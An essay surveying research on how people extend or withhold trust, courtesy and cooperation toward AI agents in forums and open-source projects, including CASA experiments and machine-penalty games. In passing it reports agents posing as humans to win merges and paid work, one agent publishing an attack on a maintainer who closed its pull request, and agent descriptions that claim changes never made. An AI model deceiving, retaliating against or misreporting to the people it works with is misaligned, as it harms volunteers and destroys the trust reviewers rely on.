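# How people misplace trust and courtesy toward AI agents in online communities

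## What trust, courtesy and benefit of the doubt are, and when they are misplaced

AI agents are computer programs, usually running on a large language model, that act through accounts and have some freedom to choose what they post or do. Many now work in online communities that people built for one another, such as discussion forums, question-and-answer sites, and open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. Members often treat these agents as they would treat other people. They thank them, explain things to them, return favours and assume good intentions, though sometimes they do the opposite when they suspect an account is a machine. Researchers and community members disagree about whether people give machines too much trust and courtesy or too little. How much they give affects how easily an agent can manipulate a community, and what happens to people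 who are mistaken for machines.

Suppose an AI agent submits a pull request, or proposed code change, to an open-source project from an account the maintainer doesn't recognize. The maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which changes to accept. The code almost works. The maintainer spends half an hour writing a reply that thanks the newcomer, explains why the project handles errors the way it does, and suggests a smaller version. Two minutes later, the agent sends a revision with warm thanks. It used the advice for this change but will not learn from it, and it may well repeat the mistake next week.

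The case is invented, but maintainers would recognise its parts. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reported on a discussion among fifteen maintainers at a Python conference, who said that they found joy in mentoring contributors and that agents were reducing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, one of whom complained of having to supply an AI with unwritten project knowledge "over and over again". *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues, which found that most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions, although people intervened on a smaller share of agents' requests than of humans'. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 28.3% of 33,707 pull requests by agents were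 merged instantly, but that agents frequently abandoned the exchange instead of revising when a reviewer gave subjective feedback.

### Disclosed and undisclosed agents

Agents are no longer rare in these communities. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, started from an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats this figure as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect, though a person may have directed and read many of the drafts. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that the site's totals generally include private projects too, so they are a poor guide to volunteer communities. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) gives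 a more relevant count. Across a million critical open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Agents also write reports and comments. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers describe a flood of AI-written security reports with few specifics. Wasser banned one account that within hours had filed dozens of pull requests and posted frivolous comments on other people's work, as if reviewing it.

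A disclosed agent carries a visible statement that the account is automated. People who reply to it may still waste time, but they know it isn't a person. An undisclosed agent poses as a person or lets others assume it is one. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an account named "Kai Gritun" that opened over 100 pull requests in two weeks and got some of them accepted into well-known projects without disclosing that it was an agent. It then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. Those maintainers had to decide how far to rely on the account while mistakenly believing it was a person.

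A person who relays a model's output falls between the two. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026), writing from the foundation behind the Zig programming language, recalled submitters who denied using a language model and then clearly passed on its mistake-filled replies in discussion. Such a person presents a reviewer with much the same problem as an agent does, though they are not an agent in the sense used here.

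### Manner, effort, reliance and charity

When people say that they "trust" an agent or are "nice" to it, they may mean courtesy, trust or benefit of the doubt. Courtesy is politeness and the considerate effort that goes with it. Trust is willingness to rely on another party's words or work without checking them first. Benefit of the doubt is choosing the favourable reading when the evidence is incomplete. The distinction is useful because a maintainer can thank an agent and then test every line it wrote, or merge its work unchecked without thanking it.

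Of these, polite wording takes the least effort. Thanking a program takes a second and does little harm, unless it draws the writer into another unnecessary exchange. Leaving out the thanks does no harm either, as long as the other party really is a program. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents felt free to be "totally blunt" when reviewing AI work. But people can mistake a person's work for a program's. A maintainer in Wasser's group told a contributor that a submission looked AI-written, when the contributor had written it personally the night before.

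In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026), ezyang, a developer who has long shepherded outside contributions into the machine-learning library PyTorch, writes that the worst outcome of a review is to put in the work "and then nothing". He recommends that reviewers close contributions they dislike with a brief explanation. He would also give each contributor one chance, after which they must do something that takes more effort to show they deserve attention. He acknowledges that this might once have seemed rude, and it is hard on beginners. A reviewer who sends only a checklist puts in too little effort if an explanation would have turned the beginner into a regular contributor.

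Reliance goes wrong when someone merges code or repeats a claim unread because it looks finished, or rejects good work without looking at it. The maintainer of a Haskell library, writing in the forum thread *Interesting LLM policy for the Zig language*, found that recent outside contributions, some of them made with AI help, were of high quality from the start. An engineer at the agent project AutoGPT, in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, described agent-written contributions as "somebody else paying for your compute". But people can easily overstate what a project loses by refusing AI-written work. The makers of Bun, a JavaScript tool, said they would not offer Zig a change that made compiling Bun four times faster, because Zig bans AI-written contributions. Willison, who relayed this, added that a Zig developer would have refused the patch on other grounds.

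People also give the benefit of the doubt about motives, which can be hard to judge from the work alone. DeDeo described on the forum LessWrong a newcomer who sent a small project clean fixes for the main problems on its list. The newcomer seemed to write every message with AI, claimed an implausible affiliation with Microsoft and had been trying pull requests at larger, unrelated projects. This could be a shy programmer with an AI tool and an inflated CV, or someone building a reputation for later use, and the clean code is consistent with both. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) separates what a machine observably does from the intentions that people read into it. On that basis, when the account is itself an agent, it is more useful to ask who set it running and for what purpose than whether it means well. Suspicion can also harm real people.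 In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a moderator of the history forum AskHistorians, recalled members accusing a famous historian of being, or using, AI, and admitted that the moderators sometimes ban real people as bots.

### Accept, check or decline

All these are cases of misallocation: giving more or less trust, effort or goodwill than the other party's reliability, accountability and the stakes warrant. For trust, some arithmetic shows what "warrant" amounts to. Anyone who receives a contribution can accept it unchecked, check it first or decline it. Let p be the chance that it is good, G the value of a good one, L the loss from letting in a bad one, and c the cost of checking. The expected returns are:

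- accept unchecked: pG − (1 − p)L
- check first: pG − c
- decline: 0

In this illustrative example, a good contribution saves volunteers 10 minutes, a bad one wastes 40, and checking a contribution takes them 2.

| Chance that the contribution is good | Accept unchecked | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0 | accept |
| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 0 | check |
| 0.15 | −32.5 | −0.5 | 0 | decline |

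Checking is better than declining once p exceeds c/G, here 0.2, and accepting is better than checking once p exceeds 1 − c/L, here 0.95. The second threshold doesn't depend on G, so how much a project wants a contribution has no bearing on whether someone should check it before accepting it. The threshold does depend on the loss, L. If L were 400 minutes, as it easily might be with a security hole, p would have to exceed 0.995 to justify accepting without a check. Reviewers seem to reason in a similar way. Rahman and colleagues asked them about AI-generated changes that had passed a project's automated tests, and 73.6% were likely to accept a low-risk cleanup without further explanation, compared with 5.4% for security-sensitive code. For human-written changes, the shares were 86.2% and 8.4%.

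The cost of checking matters just as much. With these values of G and L, once a check takes more than 8 minutes it is never the best choice, and the maintainer can only accept on faith or turn the work away. This is the squeeze that Rahman and colleagues describe, in which AI tools make a patch cheap to produce without making it correspondingly cheap to review. (The formula also flatters checking, by assuming that a check catches every fault. Several of their respondents warned that generated code can pass its tests and still fail on unusual inputs.)

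The formula leaves out what a newcomer may contribute later, which is why half an hour of kind feedback makes sense among people even though, at p = 0.9, the formula gives an expected return of only 9 minutes. Cro calls the practice "contributor poker": a reviewer bets on the person rather than the first submission, because most of the value comes after the newcomer has become a trusted regular. If there is a one in ten chance that the newcomer goes on to save the project 600 minutes, the expected return rises by 60 minutes to 69, a net gain of 39. For a program that keeps nothing from the exchange, this extra term is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, since the agent's owner may read the advice. A maintainer can also put the same advice in a configuration file of the kind that, as Rojas explains, directs coding agents within a project. Half an hour spent on that file could help every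 later agent that reads it.

Yasseri and colleagues hold that people should rely on a system according to how well it performs the current task, and that relying on it too much or rejecting it without good reason can lead to worse decisions. So p depends on the kind of work as much as on the account. An agent whose narrow fixes are merged at once may deserve a much lower p on a job that needs several rounds of revision.

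### What a courteous message is worth as evidence

A polite manner should raise trust only if it goes with reliability. Among people it often does, loosely, because a considerate, well-organised message takes effort, and people who take care over a message tend to take care over the work. Suppose 90% of people with a good contribution write such a message, and 30% of people with a bad one do. A careful message then triples the odds that the work is good. If the probability of good work was p = 0.9 before the message, it rises to about 0.96. That is above the threshold of 0.95, so the maintainer may reasonably accept the work without a check.

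An agent can produce the same message with almost no effort, whatever the state of the code. If it is always courteous, its courtesy tells the maintainer nothing about the code, and p stays at 0.9, where checking is still the better choice. A maintainer who still applies the rule for human contributors accepts the code unchecked and gets 5 minutes of value instead of 7. The loss is small each time, but it adds up with volume and is greatest where L is large.

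A polished message is not in itself a reason for suspicion. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in only 1.7% of the agAgents' pull requests it examined. The mismatched pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, and some of their descriptions claimed changes that the agent had never made. Even when a description matches the code, the code can still be bad.

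### Accountability

Trust can rest on reliability and also on accountability, meaning whether anyone can be asked to answer for the act. Cro expects contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after it is merged, because faults surface late and somebody has to discuss the repair. Before reviewing an AI-authored change, 41.8% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain it.

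An accountable submitter lowers L. If the submitter will come back and repair most of the damage, a bad contribution might waste 10 minutes instead of 40. With p still at 0.9, accepting then yields 8 and checking yields 7, so it is reasonable to take the work on trust even though it is no better than before. Accountability probably raises p as well, since people with a reputation to lose check their work more carefully before submitting it.

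A disclosure label identifies an account as a program but may not name its owner, so the label alone does not give the community a person to turn to. In one case, an agent of unknown ownership published an attack on a volunteer who had closed its pull request to the plotting library Matplotlib. The volunteer wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that no central actor can shut such agents down. An undisclosed agent is a worse problem, because the community believes it does have a person to turn to. A good record does not make up for a missing owner, because it predicts future conduct only while the account is used for the same purposes. Wasser had heard of accounts that earned trust through valid contributions before their owners put them to harmful use.

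### Four views

Some argue that people are too generous to machines, because fluent prose and humanlike cues trigger politeness and reciprocity that machines have not earned. Others think people are too harsh, and cite the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, even when it behaves exactly as a human would. Some hold that being labeled a machine matters less than behavior, and that people come to treat an agent according to what it does over repeated interactions. Others would separate courtesy from trust, staying polite to every account while trusting none of them without a reason.

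## The view that people are too generous to machines

Those who think people are too generous to machines doubt that knowing an agent is a machine does much to change how people treat it. For example, a maintainer might thank a labelled agent for a patch while knowing that the thanks will please nobody. They argue that people learn the rules of conversation so early, and practise them so often, that a few familiar cues are enough to make people follow them. Agents in online communities provide many of these cues. They write fluently, reply to what someone has just written, and fill roles, such as contributor or helper, that until recently only people filled. If the argument is right, a disclosure label won't be enough to bring people's courtesy and effort into line with what an agent warrants, because people respond before they think about what the agent is.

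### Social rules without belief in a mind

The argument goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, who worked with various colleagues under the slogan "computers are social actors". They took established findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In the talk *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992), Nass reported that even experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried to get people to see a computer as a teammate by giving the person and the computer a shared identity and making them depend on each other.

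In the 1992 talk, Nass called this anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them. Nass and Moon (2000) rejected that explanation because participants firmly denied treating the computer as a person, and a belief is an odd explanation for the behaviour of people who say they don't hold it. Nass and Moon preferred to explain it as mindlessness, an idea from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In that paper's best known field experiment, a stranger asked to go ahead of someone at a photocopier. For a small favour, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though everybody at a photocopier has to make copies. People seemed to notice that they were given a reason without considering what it was. When the favour was larger, the empty reason stopped helping. Popular retellings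 can omit such details, and *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, uses the study's figures to dispute one retelling.

On this account, people are polite to a computer because its cues call up a social script, which they follow without considering whether it has feelings. Reeves and Nass (1996) gave an evolutionary reason for this in *The Media Equation*. For nearly all of human history only living things behaved socially, so the brain didn't need a separate routine for anything else. They also claimed that the response is automatic and appears in everyone. This makes the theory testable, because neither knowledge nor familiarity should then weaken the response much.

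### Three experiments with plain computers

The politeness experiment rests on the rule that people tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass gave their own book as an example. If one of them phoned to ask how you liked it, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be franker with another caller. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people are equally tactful with a computer. Thirty students each worked through a lesson of 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and rated how much they already knew about each one. They believed that the program was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. They then took a 12-question test, and the screen showed every student a score of eight correct answers.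 It also displayed praise for the computer's performance as a tutor, which made it clear that the polite response was to praise it too.

Finally, the students rated the computer on a list of adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". A third did so at the same computer, a third at an identical one, and a third on paper. Those who stayed at the same computer gave the most positive ratings. Heyselaar, who repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 at the same computer and 4.5 at the other one. Answers given at the same computer also varied less, as one would expect if people were telling similar white lies instead of giving their own opinions. The researchers had removed nearly everything humanlike from the program, which had no face or voice, never used "I" and expressed no feelings. A second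 study, of 30 people, found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

Everyone had the same lesson, so the quality of the tutoring can't explain the gap. If the result carries over to agents, a community that lets an agent ask "did this help?" at the end of its own message will get kinder answers than one that uses a separate form.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, looked at what people do for a computer after it has helped them. They gave 76 people a task that required information, and a computer ran what looked like a web search. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a second task, which seemed unrelated, participants could compare colours on a screen to help a computer build a palette suited to human eyes. They could do as much or as little of this as they liked. Half worked on the computer that had run their search,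 and the rest on an identical machine. Among those who had received useful results, the averages were:

| | Same computer | Identical second computer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
| Comparisons correct | 4.47 | 3.19 |

The second computer controls for mood. A successful search might put people in a good mood and make them readier to do favours, but that would benefit either machine. Staying at the same computer doesn't explain the result either, because people who had got mediocre results and stayed made more mistakes than those who moved to the other one. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation. The remaining non-social explanation is that participants might reasonably think a machine that has just proved useful is more worth improving.

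Fogg and Nass also describe the returned help as better work, but their numbers support this less convincingly. They counted correct comparisons, and people who do more comparisons will usually get more right. Going by the averages, about 41% of the comparisons were correct at the same computer and 54% at the other, so participants gave the same computer more help, but not more careful help. The short conference paper also has some statistical slips. One result meets the strictest significance level in the table but is marked at a weaker one, and the degrees of freedom for the interaction tests don't fit an experiment with four groups and 76 people. The direction of the effect therefore deserves more confidence than its exact strength.

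People often reciprocate a personal detail with one of their own. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether they do the same with a computer that displayed a few facts about itself before each question. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous et al., 2026) reproduces an example, in which the computer displays text saying that it can run at up to 266 MHz, that most users never need such speed, and that it therefore "rarely gets used to its full potential". It then asks for the reader's biggest disappointment in life. People revealed more after such preambles than when they saw the questions alone, and more when the mild questions came before the intimate ones. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that an intimate exchange can affect how consumers behave in later dealings.

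A processor speed is hardly personal information, so if people in Moon's experiment responded to it by confiding something, they were following the form of the exchange and ignoring its content, much as people did at the photocopier. But a preamble can also work by giving a reason. Themistocleous and colleagues cite earlier research in which a website got more answers when it explained why it wanted a piece of information than when it made an unrelated statement. In their own experiment, 1,276 people answered 18 questions on matters such as drug use and medical conditions, in one of 27 versions, and statements that justified a request increased disclosure. Moon's preambles gave no reasons, so reasons can't explain that result, though they may explain much of what people tell chatbots today.

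Later attempts to reproduce the effect with conversational AI have had mixed results. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026), users shared deeper thoughts over time with one chatbot that disclosed things about itself, while another chatbot created no intimacy despite deep disclosures. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026) reports that people felt closer to partners whose replies disclosed more, but disclosure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness (a correlation of 0.24). Someone seeking private information could exploit even a modest tendency of this sort.

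### Virtual agents and chatbots

Nass's computers were deliberately plain. Today's agents have names, pictures and a casual manner, so the theory should apply more strongly to them. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an experiment led by Jianan Zhou at Imperial College London, in which 244 people aged 18 to 62 played an on-screen game of catch with another human and a virtual agent. In some games the other human shared the ball fairly, and in others they excluded the agent by throwing only to the participant. When the agent was excluded, most participants compensated by throwing to it more often, although they knew it was virtual.

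Bystanders often respond this way to a person whom others exclude. Still, participants gave up nothing by throwing to the agent, and the unfair player was human. A participant could have been correcting that person's conduct, or evening up the game, without any sympathy for the agent. The researchers warn that people normally meet such agents in conversation, and that some participants may have found the game strange. The effect was also stronger in older participants, which does not fit easily with the idea of a reflex that everyone shares equally, though it could mean only that older people care more about fair play.

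Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied a situation closer to the one maintainers face, in which a machine does poor work and then apologises. Another 244 people labelled 20 images, such as pictures of a cat or an owl, with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's first 12 suggestions were right and its last eight were wrong. It then followed a script in which it apologised, gave reasons and promised to improve. The researchers varied three humanlike cues: whether the chatbot had a human identity, how much emotion its messages expressed, and whether it used non-verbal signs such as emoticons. They measured how much participants comforted the chatbot and how willing they were to give it practical help.

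All three cues led people to offer the chatbot more comfort. A human identity and emotional language also made them more willing to give practical help. Participants who saw either of these two cues felt more empathy for the chatbot and therefore supported it more. This is the clearest case of misplaced goodwill in these experiments, because the chatbot made the same mistakes in every version and its work had not earned the extra support.

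However, the experiment was about support, not reliance. Li and colleagues also don't regard the kindness as a mistake, and point out that people who help a machine may improve its performance and feel better themselves. Their participants could explain their behaviour. Some said they felt for the chatbot in its situation, and others said it seemed human. These explanations don't fit well with mindlessness in the strict sense, in which people respond socially without noticing and deny it afterwards.

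Social.AI is an app on which a person posts to followers who are all AI agents, of types the user chooses. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, first analysed 883 public comments about the app from sites such as Reddit and Instagram. The largest category, with 238 comments, was worry about risks such as an illusory social life or the "death of the Internet". Only 36 comments described feeling cared for or helped, though among the brief verdicts 96 were favourable and 67 unfavourable. The researchers then had 20 people use the app for seven days and keep a diary. These users brought social expectations to the agents, and at first the agents met some of them. Later the users tired of replies that all sounded alike, shallow connections and constant flattery.

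People may scoff in public at something they would do in private, but comparing the comments with the diaries is weak evidence of this. The commenters and the diarists were different people, and many of the commenters may never have opened the app. The diaries are better evidence that experience affects goodwill toward the agents, since it can apparently fade within a week. Reeves and Nass left little room for that effect.

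### Weaker than among people, and fading

The three founding experiments only compare different ways of dealing with a computer, so they can't show that people treat computers and people alike. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) compared the two directly. In the experiment, 130 students imagined being stranded in the desert by a plane crash and discussed by text how to rank twelve salvaged items by their importance for survival. Half believed they were writing to a computer program and half to a student in the next room, but all received replies from the same scripts. Those who thought they were writing to a student wrote 35 words per comment instead of 28 and spent 89 seconds on each instead of 72. The difference was larger for remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, agreement, personal details and occasional hostility. They made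 11.9 of these on average, compared with 2.8 in the other group.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people made more effort to appease or engage an interviewer they thought was human. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return, which would fit the machine penalty. So people can respond socially to a machine and still treat it much less generously than they would a person.

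When an agent is undisclosed, however, the same result supports the view that people are too generous to machines. Shechtman and Horowitz's students were all writing to a lookup table, but those who believed they were writing to a person made four times as many relationship remarks. An agent that passes for a newcomer to a project is likely to get the attention a newcomer would get.

The favours in all these experiments are also small. Fogg and Nass's participants gave the helpful computer an extra 44 seconds. Half an hour of feedback on a pull request is a much larger favour, and by Langer and colleagues' own account, people stop following the script automatically once a request takes real effort. A maintainer about to merge code that protects users' passwords has good reason to stop and think. Reflex is most plausible in small courtesies and quick ratings, where the harm comes mainly from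 repetition. Spending 44 seconds on each of a thousand agent messages would take more than 12 hours.

Heyselaar's replication raises a more basic doubt about whether the politeness effect still exists. It followed the original scripts with 132 people, 74 of whom rated the computer on the same machine and 58 on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. The answers also varied about equally, so there was no sign of white lies. The original comparison had about ten people in each group and found a gap of roughly one and a half standard deviations. That is very large for social psychology, and small samples tend to exaggerate effects of this kind. The replication rules out an effect near that size, though it could have missed one of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

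Heyselaar thinks the effect was real and has worn off. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers to write documents and email, and a computer that taught, tested and commented was a novelty. If that is the explanation, people will stop treating chatbots socially once they are used to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) replies that chatbots are still new and give far richer social cues than a desktop computer. Both are fair points, but it is unclear what counts as "new". Heyselaar treats a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer new, but today's chatbots as still new. Unless researchers define "new" beforehand, the theory can fit almost any result.

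Heyselaar also raises the possibility that, because people now assume computers share data, participants in the next room felt they were still addressing the same system and were polite in both places. Both averages are close to the original polite score of 5.6, which is consistent with this. Settling the question would take a further experiment, perhaps one in which researchers told half the participants that the two machines were not connected. Either way, the replication weakens the claim that any computer triggers the response in anyone, but it provides much less evidence about an agent with a name, a profile picture and a warm way of writing.

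The best evidence on whether politeness toward conversational AI fades comes from *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025). In the study, 1,684 people completed a sequence of text tasks with an AI system shown with no icon, a robot icon or a human face. The researchers measured politeness by linguistic markers in what people wrote. Politeness fell as people continued, rose temporarily at the start of a second task, and declined faster than in a benchmark set of conversations between humans. Younger participants were less polite overall, and the human face kept people polite for longer.

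The comparison with humans is the weaker part of this study, because the benchmark conversations came from a separate dataset and may have differed in other ways besides the partner. The effect of the face is better supported, because the researchers assigned the icons at random. Together, the results fit a revised version of Nass's theory, which *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises. In this version, people with enough experience of machines develop separate scripts for them, which gradually replace the human scripts they had been using with machines. A regular in a busy project might then become brisk with agents without deciding to, while a newcomer might still thank them.

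### Belief, habit or better answers

People could be polite to a machine because they believe it has a mind, out of habit, or to get better answers. A reminder that an account is automated might correct the belief but would do little to change the habit, and someone who is polite to get better answers isn't being generous.

The pattern Lazebnik and colleagues found looks most like habit. People tend to put greetings and careful requests at the start of a conversation, and a new task is a new start, so habit would briefly restore their manners then. A belief that the AI had feelings would presumably last from one message to the next. Such a belief better explains the effect of the human face and the consoling by Li and colleagues' participants, but these findings aren't decisive, because people can feel for a character in a film without thinking the character exists.

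The tactical explanation fails for the founding experiments, because the students who rated the tutor had finished their lesson and had nothing to gain from flattering it. A face icon also shouldn't matter to someone who only wants better output. The tactical explanation may apply better to experienced chatbot users. In Lazebnik and colleagues' raw figures, frequent AI users seemed less polite, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Heavy users may have decided that politeness gets better results, or they may just talk to AI as they talk to everybody. Researchers could test this directly by telling half the participants that a filter removes all courtesies before the model receives the message, then comparing how often each group types "please".

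Unlike these experiments, online communities have an audience. When a maintainer thanks an agent in a public thread, other contributors read it, including beginners who are wondering how the project will treat them. The thanks may do some good even if they are wasted on the agent, and in that case they aren't misplaced, even if the maintainer typed them without thinking.

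## The view that people treat machines too harshly

The main evidence for the view that people treat machines too harshly is the machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with a partner believed to be a machine than with one believed to be human. People may readily thank a program, but in experiments with real payouts, where being considerate costs money, they have often been much less considerate toward machines than toward one another. They also tend to exploit a machine's cooperation more often and feel less guilty afterwards. If the penalty carries over to online communities, an agent that does its share of the work will get less in return than a human who does the same, and members may lose some of the benefit of working with it.

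### Two games about cooperation

Most of the evidence comes from two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, with each point worth two cents:

| You | Your partner | Your points | Your partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 70 | 70 |
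| cooperate | defect | 0 | 100 |
| defect | cooperate | 100 | 0 |
| defect | defect | 30 | 30 |

Whatever your partner does, you get 30 points more by defecting. But if both players reason this way, each ends up with 30 points instead of 70.

Their trust game has the same payoffs, but the players take turns. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A second player who takes the 100 can't be acting out of fear that the first player will defect, because the first player has already cooperated.

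In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 30 extra points once, but gets 40 fewer points in every later round if the partner then stops cooperating for good. Even a selfish player does better by cooperating with such a partner if the chance of another round is always above 3/7, or about 43%.

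### A better partner until people knew it was a bot

People might cooperate less with a bot because it plays badly or because they know it is a bot. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with a human and half with a bot. The researchers misled about half of each group about whether their partner was human. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and retaliates against prolonged defection.

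When people thought the bot was human, they cooperated with it 46% of the time, compared with 41% for a real human. Cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while the bot kept its partner's cooperation steady. When people knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, to below the level between people who knew they were playing with a human. It reached that level only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had declined. The researchers also told 180 participants that their human partner was a bot, and these participants cooperated less too.

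Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias that experience didn't correct. But the label made no detectable difference in the first round, when players had only their prior beliefs to go on. A clear gap appeared in the second and third rounds, whether the partner had cooperated or defected. The study could have missed a small difference in the first round, but the timing suggests that people weren't simply expecting the bot to play badly.

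A long game can also magnify a small bias. S++ adjusts the payoff it aims for. When its partners defect, it lowers this target and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from the bot adjusting to people who cooperated less at the start.

The researchers told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but these participants behaved much like those who knew only that their partner was a bot. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), although the correlation alone doesn't show that cooperating raised their earnings.

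### Expecting goodwill and not returning it

People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. Karpus and colleagues tested these explanations by asking American participants to make a choice and predict their partner's. They programmed the AI partner to cooperate as often as human players had in the same role.

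In the trust game, first players trusted the AI about as readily as a human (78% and 74%). Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% expected an AI partner to. But when the partner did cooperate, 75% returned a human's cooperation and only 34% returned the AI's. So people were willing to rely on the AI's cooperation when they stood to gain from it, but many did not return it. This is the unequal sense of obligation that Yasseri and colleagues suggested.

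People also cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, where 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. In a two-sided test, the 13-point gap would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this evidence is weaker than that from the trust game, where the gap is large enough to pass easily.

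The researchers also checked whether people just wanted to beat the machine. In a game called the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner loses points but leaves the partner with even fewer. Someone who wanted to beat the machine would defect, but 80% cooperated with the AI, close to the 86% who cooperated with a human, so people seem to have exploited the machine for the money.

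In the last of the nine experiments, the partner took a risk to help the participant, with nothing extra to gain. Of the 49 people who received this kindness from a human, 43% repaid it, compared with 22% of the 51 who received it from an AI. Those who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than those who exploited a human. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, said in The Next Web (2021) that people are "fine with letting the machine down".

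That may be less true in some countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, gave translated versions of both games to 600 people in Japan and compared them with the American participants. The table shows how many cooperated:

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% |
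| Japan, second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |

On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese participants felt about as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a human. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Japanese participants may be more willing to believe that machines have feelings, or may think more about whoever stands to gain from the machine's success.

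The data support the conclusion that the gap between how often people return a human's cooperation and how often they return an AI's is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. The paper goes further and describes the exploitation of cooperative AI as absent in Japan, which the data can't show. Japanese second players still returned the AI's cooperation ten percentage points less often than a human's, and by the researchers' own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap that small. The difference between the two countries is enough to show that human nature doesn't fix the size of the penalty, and members of an international forum may differ in how they treat the same agent.

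### Rewards, punishments and conversation

Online communities encourage cooperation with rewards such as upvotes and punishments such as bans. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested simple versions of these with nearly 2,000 people in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds, choosing in each round how many tokens to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token was worth 1.6 to the group but returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference between these players and the rest therefore came from what they believed about their partners, though it could grow as players reacted to one another.

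Without rewards or punishments, players who thought they were playing with machines gave between 2.4 and 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval). Contributions rose when players could pay either to reward or to punish one another, but the gap remained in both cases. It closed only when players could do both. The interval then ran from 1.5 tokens more for supposed machines to 2.3 tokens fewer, so a modest penalty may remain.

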